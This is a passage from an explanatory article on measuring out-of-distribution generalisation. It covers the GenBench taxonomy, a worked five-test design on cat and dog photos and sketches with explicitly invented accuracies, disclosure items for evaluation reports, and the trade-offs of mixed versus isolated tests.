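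The review also found that assumed shifts had become more common, mostly in tests of pretrained models without further training. It attributes this to large training sets that are hard to analyse and often private.

The taxonomy has become fairly well known. The journal article had 111 citations in Scopus, a citation database, by October 2026. The project's website, GenBench, has annotations of more than 400 papers and is open to additions. The ACL Anthology's page for *The workshop on generalisation (benchmarking) in NLP (GenBench)* lists proceedings for 2023 and 2024 but, as of January 2026, none for 2025. These figures don't show how many researchers fill in the cards.

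The review acknowledges several weaknesses. The categories are coarse, and two shifts of the same type can differ greatly in size. Researchers usually can't measure the difference between two natural distributions, so some labels are debatable. The review also left out studies that combine language with images or other kinds of data.

### Five tests on one grid

An evaluator who wants to separate the two abilities can build several tests around one training set. Suppose it has 45,000 cat photos, 45,000 dog photos and 10,000 cat sketches. A network trained from scratch on these images has to name the animal in five tests:

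1. Ordinary held-out data, with new images from the three training cells in the same proportions.
2. Changed frequencies, with the same three cells but 30% cat photos, 30% dog photos and 40% cat sketches.
3. An unseen combination, sketches of dogs.
4. An unseen style, paintings of cats and dogs in equal numbers.
5. An unseen combination with corruption, the sketches from test 3 with added blur.

An evaluation card would record a covariate shift for tests 2 to 5. Wiles and colleagues also separate changed frequencies from unseen values, as tests 2 and 4 do. For unseen values, they require the training data to include at least two values of the nuisance factor, so the model has a chance to learn to ignore it. The training data here meets this condition because it includes both photos and sketches.

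The evaluator also trains a reference version of each model, replacing 10,000 of the photos with sketches of dogs to keep the training set the same size. The accuracies in the table are invented.

| Test | Model A | Model B | Reference for A | Reference for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary held-out data | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 2. Changed frequencies | 92% | 92% | not needed | not needed |
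| 3. Unseen combination | 84% | 64% | 88% | 88% |
| 4. Unseen style | 64% | 84% | not needed | not needed |
| 5. Unseen combination, blurred | 60% | 60% | 64% | 84% |

Both models average 75% on the four shifted tests, but A does better on the unseen combination and B does better with a new style or blur.

The gap between each model and its reference on test 3 is the best estimate of the accuracy lost by training without sketched dogs. It is 4 points for A and 24 for B. Comparing test 3 with test 1 would overstate this loss. A's accuracy falls by 11 points between those tests, but its reference falls by 7, so most of A's drop is probably due to the difficulty of the sketches. With 500 sketches in the test, chance could explain a 4-point gap but not a 24-point one.

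Comparing tests 1 and 2 shows the effect of changed frequencies. If both models recognise 96% of photos and 86% of cat sketches, the new proportions lower their accuracy from 95% to 92%. An evaluator can calculate this drop from the results for each cell, without collecting new images.

A's accuracy is 32 points lower on paintings than on photos, and B's is 12 points lower. Paintings may be harder to recognise anyway, so measuring how much accuracy drops when they are withheld from training would require another reference model, trained on paintings. The comparison between A and B is safer because both were evaluated on the same test.

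Blurring the dog sketches lowers A's accuracy by 24 points and B's by only 4. B's accuracy had less room to fall, since guessing would give 50%, but its reference also fell by only 4 points from a much higher score. B is therefore probably robust to blur. The two models each score 60% on test 5 for different reasons, which a reader could not tell from that test alone.

This design has two weaknesses. First, a model that called every sketch a dog would score 100% on test 3, so the evaluator also has to check accuracy on cat sketches, which is 86% for both models here. Second, B's 24-point gap may come partly from a shortcut that treats sketches as cats. Adding sketches of animals that are not possible answers, as in the earlier CLIP experiment, would help show how much of the gap comes from this shortcut.

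A model can pass test 3 by ignoring style. To find out whether the models can combine two task-relevant factors, an evaluator would have to train them to name the style as well as the animal, and count an answer as correct only if both are right. Test 4 would still score only the animal, because the models never learned the label "painting".

### What should a report disclose?

The five accuracies are hard to interpret without some facts about training. The next table shows what a report could say about test 3.

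| Information | Entry for the sketches of dogs |
|---|---|
| What the model had to answer | The animal; style was a nuisance factor |
| What was withheld | Every sketch of a dog; sketches of cats and photos of dogs stayed in |
| Training stage | All training, since the network started from scratch |
| How exposure was checked | A person looked at 1,000 randomly chosen dog "photos" and found no sketches |
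| Whether the parts were covered | 45,000 images of dogs and 10,000 sketches |
| Attainable accuracy | 88%, from the reference model |

The first entry is easy to overlook. Wiles and colleagues ran two tests that could both be described as "unseen values on dSprites", using a version of the dataset in which shapes vary in colour. Every method generalised perfectly when the networks had to name the colour of shapes absent from training, but not all succeeded when the networks had to name the shape and the colour was new.

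When a report covers more than two task-relevant factors, its second entry should also include the compositional similarity index described earlier, which Camposampiero and colleagues ask researchers to consider.

The training stage matters most for pretrained models. If the network had started from CLIP, the evaluator would have withheld dog sketches only from fine-tuning, and CLIP's pretraining data probably included many of them. The evaluator should then report the combination as new to the fine-tuning data, not to the model. A 2024 GenBench shared task addressed this problem by specifying which pretraining datasets entrants should use.

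An exposure check should come with an estimate of how much it could have missed. Finding no sketches among 1,000 images means, with 95% confidence, that sketches make up at most about 0.3% of the dog photos, which still allows 135 sketches of dogs, or 0.135% of the training set. Even a leak this small could matter, because in the letter-string experiment described earlier, a model quickly learned a new sequence that made up an even smaller share of its fine-tuning data.

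Tests of operations also need a check for equivalent sequences, and comparisons between models with different training data may need more than one in-distribution test.

Attainable accuracy is the hardest entry to supply for a large language model, because outsiders can't retrain the model with the missing data. The evaluator can instead report human accuracy, or the model's accuracy after fine-tuning on separate examples of the withheld combination. Neither figure is a true ceiling, because a model may do better than people and fine-tuning may not bring out its full ability. If no estimate is available, the evaluator should state that the ceiling is unknown.

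Current reports often omit much more basic information. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) analysed about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. Of the distinct combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. Their framework also covers data splits and contamination, but these figures don't show how often reports omit those two items.

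Reuel and colleagues use separate cards from GenBench's. They collect most of the information automatically because evaluators have rarely adopted forms they must fill in by hand. An automatic system can collect information about what was withheld only if someone has published it, so the most practical place for these disclosures is probably the paper that introduces the test.

### The cost of isolating one change

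To build these tests, an evaluator has to know the value of every relevant factor in every image, so Camposampiero and colleagues used only datasets that came with such labels. Labelling 100,000 images as photos or sketches is feasible, but it is much harder to list every factor that might matter in a web-sized dataset, such as drawing material, viewpoint and lighting.

The number of possible splits also grows quickly with the number of classes and styles. DomainNet's 345 classes and six styles make 2,070 cells, and withholding one cell at a time would take 2,070 training runs. All of these runs could share a single reference model trained on the full grid. The low-compute splits described earlier withhold many cells at once, but the remaining training data cover less of the grid.

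Natural data rarely change in only one way. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) tests models on ordinary held-out data, a soft shift and a hard shift. In one dataset's hard shift, models are trained on air-quality measurements from before 1 December 2004 and tested on later ones. The season changes and the sensors drift, so the same reading may correspond to a different pollution level. This combines covariate and concept shift. The benchmark therefore uses "hard shift" as a category of severity, and its seven hard-shift tests need not share one formal type.

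Generated data avoid this problem, but results on them may be of little relevance to practical use. The GenBench review found that more than 20% of practically motivated studies used generated data or artificial splits of natural data, and it questions how far such results apply in practice. Compositional studies, too, were most often motivated by practical concerns, although the reviewers knew of little evidence that compositional models do better on natural language tasks.

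### When is a mixed test better?

Wiles and colleagues recommend evaluating algorithms in the context where people will use them. If a company wants to know how well an app will name the animals in its users' pictures, the best test is a random sample of those pictures. Some may show a new combination in a new style with poor lighting, and the company needs the app to work on them whatever the cause of the difficulty. A random sample also includes changes that nobody thought to test separately.

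Which model scores higher on a mixed test depends on the mixture. Suppose 70% of the pictures resemble the training data, 10% are sketches of dogs and 20% are paintings. With the invented scores, model A would be right 87.7% of the time and model B 89.7%. If the shares of dog sketches and paintings were swapped, A would score 89.7% and B 87.7%. The company can use a mixed test to choose a model for its current users, but a company with different users might need the other model.

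In some applications, nearly all the inputs may resemble the training data. The GenBench review raises this possibility for language models trained on very large English datasets, and recommends that researchers who think their application needs no generalisation state this and explain why. An ordinary held-out test would be enough to choose a model for such an application, though it would provide little evidence about recombination or robustness.

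A company can also get some of the benefits of isolated tests from a mixed one. If it labels a few hundred of the sampled pictures by animal, style and image quality, it can report accuracy for each group as well as overall. Rare groups may contain too few pictures for a reliable estimate, so it may have to collect more. It should leave the extra pictures out of the overall score, or weight them by how often such pictures occur among its users' pictures.
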